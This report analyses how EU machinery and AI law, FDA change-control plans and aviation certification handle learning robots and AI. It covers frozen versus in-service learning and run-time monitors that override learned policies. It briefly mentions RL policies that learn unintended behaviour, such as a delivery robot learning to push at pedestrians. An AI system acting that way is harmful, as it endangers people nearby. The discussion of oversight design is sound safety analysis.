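The European Commission's guidance has not settled the question. Its expert group on machinery set up a subgroup on AI safety functions and software safety components. In November 2025 the subgroup had 41 members and a consolidated document, according to a status report from the Machinery Expert Group (2025). *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. None covers AI safety functions, because the editors had not fully agreed on that draft. The chapter on control systems covers only protection against attacks and the log of software versions, not changes that a machine makes to its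 own rules.

The Commission planned to publish the complete guide by the end of 2026, a few weeks before the regulation applies. The guide will not be legally binding. The Council of the European Union (2023) said a regulation was replacing the old directive so that the rules would apply uniformly across member states. If national authorities read "self-evolving" differently, one could accept a robot that another orders off the market. The Commission has the power to amend the list of categories, and could prevent this by stating there whether frozen models are included.

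### A warehouse robot in two versions

Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must either work in an area enclosed by guards or protective devices, or have devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. A remote supervisor, where relevant, may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position.

In the scanner version, an RL policy chooses the route and speed. A conventional laser scanner monitors the floor ahead, and a fixed program applies the brakes when someone comes too close. The camera version has no scanner, and a neural network decides when to brake from camera images.

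The policy in the scanner version does not perform a safety function, so the manufacturer can assess the robot without a notified body. This is true even if the policy keeps learning in service, although the requirements on task, movement space and correction then apply. The regulation therefore allows in-service learning without a notified body, provided that conventional safety functions control every hazard the policy could create.

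To meet that condition, the scanner must detect a worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from at least 3.3 metres away. This figure comes from the same calculation as for the delivery robot, assuming that the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the policy learned to drive at 3 metres per second, the distance would rise to about 5.6 metres and the scanner would react too late. The robot therefore also needs a speed limit that the policy cannot change, and a load limit, because a heavier pallet can lengthen the braking distance.

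The scanner also does not protect against other hazards. The machine could tip its load onto somebody standing to one side if the policy learned to corner faster. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the policy to keep cornering speed low, the policy is carrying out a protective measure and has arguably become a safety function. A fixed limit on cornering speed would avoid this.

In the camera version, the learned model clearly performs a safety function. If it keeps learning in service, a notified body has to assess it. If it is frozen, whether it needs that assessment depends on how the disputed phrase is interpreted.

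| Product | Frozen model | Model that learns in service |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a learned controller and a conventional stop | Manufacturer assesses | Manufacturer assesses, with extra requirements on task, space and correction |
| Robot with a learned stop built in | Disputed: manufacturer or notified body | Notified body assesses the learned stop |
| Learned person detector sold separately | Probably a notified body until suitable standards exist | Notified body |

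The evidence is also much harder to produce for the camera version. Suppose the stop may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours. The manufacturer of a conventional stop can estimate its rate largely from the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody has such figures for the ways a neural network can miss a person. Showing the same rate through operation alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, by the calculation used earlier for failure-free miles. A fleet of 500 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would need 18 months, and retraining would restart the count.

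A manufacturer could get much of the benefit of learned vision by fitting both the network and the scanner. The network would slow the robot early and smoothly, and the scanner would guarantee the stop. The network would stay outside the strictest category as long as the safety argument did not depend on it. But many scanners detect objects only in a flat slice of space near the floor. If the manufacturer relied on the camera to detect a forklift's raised forks, the network would again be performing a safety function.

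### Who is responsible for a retrained robot

After the model is retrained for a new release, the tests of the scanner-triggered stop remain valid if the speed, load and braking limits have not changed. The manufacturer still has to check for hazards the scanner does not control, such as falling loads. For the camera version, the manufacturer has to test the stop again and cannot assume that the old model's certificate covers the new one.

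The Machinery Regulation also makes anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" of a machine responsible for assessing it. The modification can be physical or digital, but it must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require either new protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength.

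An update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification. A warehouse owner who retrains the policy to drive faster might be making one, if the robot then needs an extra scanner. The definition works less well for learned safety functions. If the owner retrains the camera model and it then misses more people, the risk increases, but the obvious remedy is to restore the old model. That requires no new guard or protective device, so on a literal reading the retraining might not count as a substantial modification.

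### Robots that cannot simply stop

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025, with one part on the robot and another on its application. The standard relies on separate safety functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, that must meet set levels of reliability. This suits the scanner version, where the safety functions can limit what the learned controller does. It is less helpful for a learned stop, because the reliability of the electronics is a poor guide to how often the network misses a person.

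Existing standards may not cover the regulation's requirements for self-evolving behaviour. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), from CECE, the association of European construction-equipment makers, reports that the Commission aims to carry over most harmonised standards from the old directive. This gives manufacturers continuity, but a carried-over standard gives no presumption of conformity for self-evolving behaviour unless it addresses that behaviour.

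The established standard for personal-care robots is ISO 13482, from 2014, which the service-robot draft mentioned at the start is to replace. ISO has also begun work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, including legged ones. Such robots need separate treatment because cutting the power can create a new danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or physically interacting with somebody. It suggests that the robot instead move to the state with the least risk for the task, for example by putting the load down and crouching.

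A humanoid that loses power might buckle at the knees or topple. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall fell over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. Even a slower fall could seriously injure a person beside the robot.

The regulation normally requires the energy supply to a machine's motors to be cut once the machine has stopped. Where operation requires it, a machine may instead keep the power on while it monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and may trigger protective movements. These provisions would allow a humanoid to crouch before it switches off. They do not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, for which the regulation separately requires safe slowing, stopping and immobilisation. It is unclear which set of rules applies when a robot's legs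 hold it up while it lifts a box.

The larger difficulty is that the design of the scanner version does not work for a humanoid that balances with an RL policy. On a wheeled robot, a conventional stop can override the learned controller completely. To stop safely, the humanoid may need its policy to keep running until it has crouched. If keeping its balance protects people nearby, the policy is probably performing a safety function, which again raises the question of whether a frozen model is self-evolving.

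Manufacturers can avoid this by keeping people out of reach. In an enclosed area with guarded gates, a conventional system can switch off the humanoid when somebody enters, as long as it cannot fall on them. The robot then loses the ability to work beside people, which is often the reason for giving it a human shape. A tested crouching routine that does not depend on the learned policy would preserve more of that ability, but it would have to work from every posture the policy might produce, including mid-stride.

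### How the Digital Omnibus divided the rules

Until July 2026, a learned safety function in a machine was subject to requirements from both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, including the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation will instead contain the technical requirements for high-risk AI. As EUROGIP explains, manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment rather than two.

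The requirements do not exist yet, and the Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Manufacturers may therefore have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements for about 18 months after January 2027.

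Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. This helps only once those standards are available, and lawmakers cited delays in preparing them as one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. These acts have to fit into an annex about how manufacturers design and build machines, but several of the AI Act's duties concern what a company does after sale. If the Commission reduces monitoring to requiring that machines can store data, there may be no obligation for anyone to look at the data.

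The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Lawmakers explained that a system intended solely for automation or better performance does not perform a safety function. The policy in the scanner version has such a purpose, but it might still qualify under the failure criterion if a malfunction could tip a pallet onto someone.

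As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treated such a component as high-risk only if the product also needed a third-party assessment. If that condition still applies, the new AI requirements will not apply to the scanner version, because its manufacturer can assess it without a third party. The meaning of "self-evolving", which is unresolved, would then determine whether a frozen learned stop function built into a robot needs assessment by a notified body and whether the new AI requirements apply to it.

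## Changes approved in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

The Machinery Regulation treats planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones, but it doesn't specify what a plan should contain. American medical device law specifies this in detail. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change plan with a new device, describing future changes and the tests each must pass. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act contains a similar but shorter provision.

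### What the American statute allows

Most new devices that need FDA authorisation take one of three routes. Premarket approval, the strictest, requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. A later change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new submission.

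In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that are consistent with an authorised plan by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (§ 360e–4 of the U.S. Code). FDA may authorise a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", so a manufacturer can't sell a poor device on the promise that later training will improve it. A similar rule for delivery robots would prevent a company from releasing a clumsy robot to learn on the pavement.

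The statute also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. If a company repeatedly changes its device under a plan, a competitor claiming equivalence must compare its own device with the version FDA originally authorised. This prevents small losses of performance from those changes becoming the starting point for the next product. A changed version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

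### The three parts of a plan

The latest edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains each at length. The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan binds the manufacturer. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

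The first part describes the planned changes, which FDA recommends limiting to a few specific ones that the company can each test. Suitable changes include retraining on the same type of input to improve performance, making the device compatible with another make of scanner, and extending its use to a subgroup of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The device must keep its intended use.

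The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also fixes the pass marks in advance. The company compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up over many updates, which was a problem under the UN rules. If a version fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the result and doesn't release that version.

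In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It also has to consider the effects on the device's other software and its hardware. This would be useful for robots, where a more accurate camera can make a planner perform worse if the planner had been compensating for the old camera's errors.

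### One change inside the plan and one outside it

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, may not be more than an agreed margin below the original's.

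FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original model detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points, which makes the minimum 87 per cent. The retrained model detects 1,790 of 2,000 test episodes, or 89.5 per cent. The lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 88.2 per cent, which is above the minimum. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the model, update the labelling and tell users, without a new submission. With only 200 test episodes, the same 89.5 per cent would have a lower limit of about 85.3 per cent, and the model would fail. If a plan specified the margin but not the size or confidence level of the test, the same model could therefore pass or fail depending on the test the manufacturer chose.

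In the version of the example that falls outside the plan, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged but also lets the model predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but it needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. An early warning could lead doctors to treat patients who would have remained stable, a risk that the plan's measures do not capture.

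A company also needs a new submission if it makes a planned change but tests it differently from how the plan specified. In another of FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular hospitals. The manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer), so the plan no longer covers the change. This strict rule prevents a company from choosing a more favourable test after seeing the results.

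### Updates that a device makes by itself

FDA's December 2024 edition covers updates that software installs without human review, which FDA also calls continuous learning. The plan must state whether updates are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every device gets the same update or each adapts to its own hospital or patient. FDA will consider automatic updates but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on the range of possible updates and discuss them with the agency first. FDA doesn't specify those limits, and the manufacturer makes the change in all six of FDA's worked examples.

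In-service learning could fit such a plan if the device trained a copy of its model, ran the copy through the agreed tests and installed it only if it passed. A fixed program, rather than a person, would check the new parameters before they took effect, and that program would have to be very reliable. Suppose 100 robots each produce one candidate policy a week, a tenth of the candidates are worse than the approved policy, and the tests wrongly pass 5 per cent of the worse ones. Across the fleet, robots would install a worse policy about 26 times a year.

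### How companies have used the plans

Of the 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (about one in six) had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Radiology accounted for 15 of them, neurology for four and anaesthesiology for three. These figures don't show which kinds of change the plans allow. Radiology has most of the AI devices anyway, so its count is weak evidence that plans suit software that reads images. Plans may suit such software because an old scan can test a new model as well as it tested the old one.

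*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the locked test set. Before releasing the update, the developers also had to check that it performed no worse than the original for subgroups of patients.

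Surgical systems are closer to robots, because some of them move instruments inside the body. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, recommends change plans for digital surgery that incorporates continuous learning, particularly where the risk is moderate or high. It argues that FDA review could otherwise delay improvements for patients. That is a good reason to want a faster route, but patients' safety depends on the plan's tests, which are harder to design for a machine that acts than for one that reads scans.

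### The AI Act's version

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Because the exception mentions performance, a provider could not rely on it if learning changed the system's performance in a way the documentation did not describe.

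Read literally, this wording covers systems that learn in service but not a frozen model that engineers retrain for each release. This gap probably makes little difference, because Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes from the definition of "substantial modification" for every kind of system.

The Act requires less detail than FDA does. The documentation must describe the planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but the Act doesn't prescribe pass marks or a comparison with the original version. FDA reviews every plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the Act the provider carries out the assessment itself for many high-risk uses and may be the only one to have examined the plan.

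Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any of these feedback loops that remain. For example, if a delivery robot edges towards people and they step aside, its records will show that pedestrians give way. Further training then teaches it to push harder, which endangers people who can't move quickly. In RL, a policy's actions always influence what it observes next, so a provider can't remove the loop, but it can find and reduce the resulting biases, for instance by training the robot with some pedestrians who don't give way.

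*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell devices with static models. The proposed reform would add change plans to EU medical device law. The paper objects that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative devices.

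### Which products the Act reaches, and when

The Act affects cars only indirectly. Only a few of its provisions apply to vehicles that need type approval, and Articles 15 and 43 are not among them. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components under the vehicle laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These include Article 15 but not Article 43, which is in a separate part of the Act on assessment procedures. Article 15's duty on feedback loops could therefore become part of vehicle law, but adding Article 43's exception for planned changes would need a separate decision. Software updates to cars remain subject to the UN rules.

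The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027.

| Product or use | How the high-risk rules apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists itself, such as safety components in the management of road traffic | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need a third-party assessment | Directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
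| Machinery, including most robots | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Through future rules under the vehicle laws | No fixed date |

### Describing a policy's changes in advance

A change plan for a delivery robot might allow retraining to reduce needless stops, as long as collisions and close passes do not increase. It might also allow a new camera of the same type. A higher top speed or a move from pavements to roads would probably need new approval, much as a new intended use does for a medical device.

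A plan approved in advance can cover retraining even if it alters every parameter in a network. FDA's patient-monitor plan describes the change by its results, such as fewer false alarms, and does not specify the parameters. Describing changes this way would help with the difficulty of classifying a retrained model under the UN rules. A plan could also cover the driving policy that Apple's researchers trained, whose style engineers can alter without retraining, by specifying which settings they had tested.

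The harder problem is that a policy can do many more things than an alarm. The patient monitor either sounds or stays silent, so sensitivity and the false-alarm rate describe most of what it does. A robot that makes fewer needless stops may do so by passing behind people, crossing to the kerb or speeding up to get ahead of them. Siebinga and Abbink's robots never hit the simulated pedestrian but swerved for no evident reason, and they would have passed under a plan that counted only collisions. A plan for a policy therefore needs a long list of behaviours that must stay the same, and that list will be incomplete.

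Advance approval would not necessarily have caught Waymo's school-bus fault. A plan could easily have listed the change in the August 2025 release, "better prediction of what other road users intend". FDA's approach, which considers how a change affects other functions, would also have required tests of the whole vehicle. But like an examiner under the Chinese rules, the company would have found the fault only if its tests included a loading school bus.

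The correction would have been a worse fit. Few plans would have listed a new priority between stopping for school buses and clearing the way for them, because nobody knew that the two conflicted. Under FDA's rules, a significant change that isn't in the plan probably needs a new submission, so the plan would speed up routine improvements but not an urgent, unexpected correction. Regulators could reduce this problem by always allowing a company to restrict where the product operates or to return to an earlier approved version. FDA already asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for going back. Waymo could perhaps have removed the fault by returning to an earlier version, but it would also have lost whatever the August release had improved.

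### Keeping the test valid

Fibresolve's developers could compare two versions on the same patients because a patient's scan does not depend on which version reads it. With RL, the policy helps determine which situations arise. If $d_{\pi}$ is the mix of situations that policy $\pi$ encounters and $c(s,\pi(s))$ is the expected cost of its action in situation $s$, its average cost in service is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_{\text{new}}}}\left[c(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s))\right]$$

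A test set recorded under the old policy measures something different:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_{\text{old}}}}\left[c(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s))\right]$$

The difference can reverse the result. Suppose 99 per cent of the old policy's situations are on open pavement, where it has one collision per 100,000 situations, and 1 per cent are in tight gaps, where it has one per 1,000. That comes to about 20 collisions per million situations. The new policy has 20 per cent fewer collisions in both settings, so a test on the old mix of situations would show about 16 per million. But because the new policy is better at gaps, it enters them more often, and they now make up 5 per cent of its situations. In service it has about 48 collisions per million, more than twice the old policy's rate.

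Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to situations that will arise more often under the new policy. Here each gap would count about five times as much. The correction fails for situations that never arose under the old policy, and it becomes unstable over long sequences. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to choose the recorded action at each of 100 steps, that trip gets a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, and can outweigh thousands of others.

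Medicine has a milder form of the same problem, because a ventilator's settings affect the patient's breathing, which affects the next recommendation. In FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer therefore checks the retrained model against patient outcomes and adverse events, using newly collected clinical data. So the method can work without a fixed set of examples, though testing is then slower and more expensive.

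For a robot, the plan could fix a test procedure instead of a test set. The company would run each new policy in a closed-loop simulation with agreed scenarios and pass marks. It could keep part of the paired comparison by starting the old and new policies from identical situations. It would then release the new policy in stages and check whether the robots encounter the mix of situations the simulation predicted. In the example above, counting how often the robots entered tight gaps would reveal the problem well before the collisions did.

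This makes the simulator the weakest part of the evidence. It will gradually stop resembling the street if the company never updates it, but after an update, new results can be compared with old ones only if the company also reruns the originally approved policy. The plan should provide for these updates and reruns from the start, because FDA treats an unplanned change of reference standard as a reason for a new submission.

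FDA also expects developers to keep test data out of training. The equivalent for RL is to test the policy in a simulator it has not trained in. Under such a rule, Waymo would find it hard to argue that tests based on its shared foundation model are independent.

Reusing test data makes the results less reliable, even when the data are kept separate from the training data. FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data to explain how they will avoid learning too much from the results. Suppose a company tests 20 retrained policies, none of them truly better than the original, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing significantly better. The chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. Using new scenarios for each release or limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk.

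### Learning by trial among the public

A change plan covers putting a new version into use. In-service RL also requires the robot to try actions whose results are not yet known. None of those trials is part of a version that has passed the tests, even if the policy they eventually produce passes.

Medical law has separate rules for research on patients. FDA asks whether data collection complies, where applicable, with the regulations on human subject protection and clinical investigations. A hospital that varied ventilator settings at random to see the effects would be conducting research on its patients, and would normally need ethical review and the patients' consent. A robot that varies how closely it passes people in order to learn from their reactions is doing something similar to pedestrians, who have not agreed to it and get no notice when its software changes. If a regulator adopted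 the change plan for robots without the rules on research, these pedestrians would lack the protections that medical law gives patients.

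## Aviation: frozen models and run-time monitors

Aviation authorities have so far avoided the problem of trials among the public by working mainly on models that finish learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats learning in service as a research subject, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added RL to its draft guidance only in 2026. Aviation engineers have an argument that could one day persuade authorities to allow learning after approval. It relies on a run-time monitor, a simple, verified component that takes control before an unverified one causes harm.

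### Tracing every line of code

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and write code to meet them. They must also trace each line of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that were not required. The standard's strictness depends on the software's design assurance level, which ranges from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety).

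At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code tells the pilot to climb if another aircraft is below and there is room above. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false in each. A neural network that gives the same advice may contain no such decision to test.

As with ISO 26262, engineers can trace requirements only as far as the network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) attributes this to the fact that the lowest-level requirements come from training rather than from an engineer who could justify each one. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to list the ways a network could fail. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the network, the system around it and the whole aircraft.

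The FAA is exploring three "Overarching Properties" with NASA as an alternative to DO-178C. The developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the product carries it out, and that anything else the product does is harmless. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that the properties are harder to enforce because they come without a checklist, and that few had adopted them. The FAA considers harmlessness the largest challenge for AI. Harmlessness is especially hard to show for an RL policy, because training rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that no requirement mentions.

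### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", a frozen model that stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change through in-service learning.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards and don't prescribe how engineers build it. However, there is no accepted method of showing that a learned system meets this requirement. Developers can retrain a system and release new versions, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA recognises that this limits how often developers can update, and wants future methods to call for evidence in proportion to the revision, but it doesn't yet specify what that evidence would be. The designer remains responsible for the system, and the FAA avoids describing AI in human terms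 partly because such descriptions make it less clear who is accountable.

The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a system that would count as learned AI. The system trains in a simulator, with rewards for goals that include keeping aircraft safely apart. Its policy is then fixed before it receives live traffic data in a trial, and the system does not communicate directly with pilots.

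Nobody can examine each version of a learning AI before use, so the FAA says the developer would have to assure the learning process itself. It mentions active monitoring and repeated certification as possible subjects of new regulations. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It expected work on learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years and gave that work lower priority.

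The FAA wants to start with applications where failure does less harm, such as small drones. Developers can then gain practical experience without having to produce the evidence an airliner would need, but success on a small drone would provide little evidence about the rare failures that matter most on an airliner.

### What European guidance covers

EASA's published guidance and its separate proposed rules cover different kinds of learning. EASA's Level 1 covers AI that assists people. At Level 2, AI can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 people may have little or no chance to intervene.

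| EASA document | Learning covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, without RL | Published, but not definitive guidance |
| Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds RL and Level 3, among other things | Comments closed in August 2026 |

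EASA offers the concept paper as an early indication of what it may expect from applicants. The rule proposal has more legal weight. It responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through the industry's own rules, much as they do for cars. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers learning from labelled examples and finding patterns in unlabelled data, with RL to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments and planned a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

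A company with a frozen RL policy therefore has draft guidance on its training method but no corresponding rule, not even a draft one. Accepting RL as a training method also doesn't settle whether a policy may keep learning in service. When EASA (2026) announced Proposed Issue 03, it described new techniques and levels of automation but didn't address that question. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed configuration control as part of AI assurance. This means keeping an exact record of which version is installed, which would be difficult if each aircraft changed its own parameters.

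Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, set up a joint group to write ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for learned components. In March 2024 EASA described the standard as in development, and the FAA's roadmap that July gave no completion date. EASA's conference paper doesn't mention the standard. The FAA describes it as a standard for learned AI and expects that different types of learning may need further standards, so it may not fully cover even a frozen RL policy.

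Certification projects have continued without it. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with its safety assessed continuously in service. Such a system is easier to certify than one that controls an aircraft, because it can be tested on recorded images.

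### ACAS X, an optimised policy in a table

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the rules of its predecessor, TCAS, by considering scenarios. For ACAS X, they instead scored the possible outcomes and had a computer work out the best advice. The FAA describes the result as weighted risk models developed through machine learning. As in RL, the policy is optimised against a numerical score, but the computer calculates it from a model of how aircraft move rather than learning it by trial and error. The method is therefore closer to planning than to RL as defined here.

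The state includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they are closest, and the advice already given. For every state $s$ and possible advice $a$, the computer calculates an expected total cost:

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards.

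In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 100, because needless alerts distract pilots. With 25 seconds left, staying silent leads to a near collision 3 per cent of the time, for an expected penalty of 300. Advising a climb reduces the chance to 0.5 per cent, for an expected penalty of 100 + 50 = 150, so the system should advise a climb. With 40 seconds left, nine in ten encounters will resolve without an alert, and the tenth will reach the 25-second situation. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.1 × 150 = 15, much less than the 100 for an alert, so the system should stay silent for now.

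The computer stores these costs in a table. A grid with 40 altitude differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 40 time steps and seven kinds of previous advice would have 7 million states. In flight, the software looks up the costs for the current situation, allowing for uncertainty in the sensor readings, and gives the advice with the lowest cost. Engineers can trace the look-up code to requirements in the usual way, but not each number in the table. However, the table is finite and fixed, and anyone with a copy can check its contents.

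Like the penalties described earlier, this calculation accepts some collisions in exchange for fewer alerts, so the costs alone don't show that the system is safe. The developers tested the policy in many simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of real air traffic. A standard measure is the risk ratio, the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If a million encounters produced 10,000 near collisions without the system and 500 with it, the ratio would be 5 per cent. When the results revealed a weakness, the developers could adjust the costs or the model, calculate a new table and repeat the tests. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a performance standard for ACAS X in 2018. The approved product doesn't learn in flight, and any new table would have to be tested.

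ACAS X is a useful precedent, but its task is unusually well suited to this approach. It issues advice only in the last moments of a rare encounter, so the advice has little influence on which encounters arise, and testers can try old and new tables on nearly the same set of encounters. That would not work for a delivery robot or a car, because its policy helps determine which situations arise. The table would also become impossibly large if the state had to include everything a car's camera captures.

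### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor suits policies that engineers cannot check in advance. It resembles the shields and barrier filters described earlier, but it hands control to a separate fallback controller instead of making the smallest possible correction. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The monitor uses the rule

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if every state the aircraft could reach before the switch takes effect is in } R \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

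The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still work, which is often well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a drone inspects buildings, and its fallback is to brake and hover. If it flies towards a wall at speed $v$, the monitor must switch when the measured distance falls to

$$d = v\,(\Delta + \tau) + \frac{v^2}{2b} + e$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between checks, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts, $b$ the braking rate and $e$ the largest error in the measured distance. At 12 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 4 metres per second squared and an error of up to 2 metres, the monitor must switch at 24.8 metres.

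An engineer can verify that calculation line by line under DO-178C without knowing anything about the policy. Similarly, according to EASA's conference paper, an AI tool that an aviation company uses on the ground may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

### What has to be true of the model and the fallback

The monitor's model must allow for the worst conditions in which the drone may fly. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared and the model still uses 4, the monitor will switch too late. Even with a perfect distance measurement, the drone could hit the wall at 4.9 metres per second. Engineers can assume weaker braking from the start, but the drone then has to stay farther from the buildings it inspects.

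The monitor must also detect the hazard, preferably with sensors the policy doesn't use. Suppose the policy creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor or fallback fails in one of every 10,000 such situations. That gives one accident in 10 million hours. But if one dangerous situation in 100 arises because a sensor shared by the policy and monitor misses an obstacle, the monitor misses it too, and an accident occurs about every 100,000 hours, however well engineers verified the software.

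The fallback must work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, including unusual states that only a learned policy would produce. A hover controller tested in level flight may not recover a drone that is rolling sharply. The policy must not be able to delay or block the switch. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the policy, or the drone could alternate rapidly between the two controllers at the edge of $R$.

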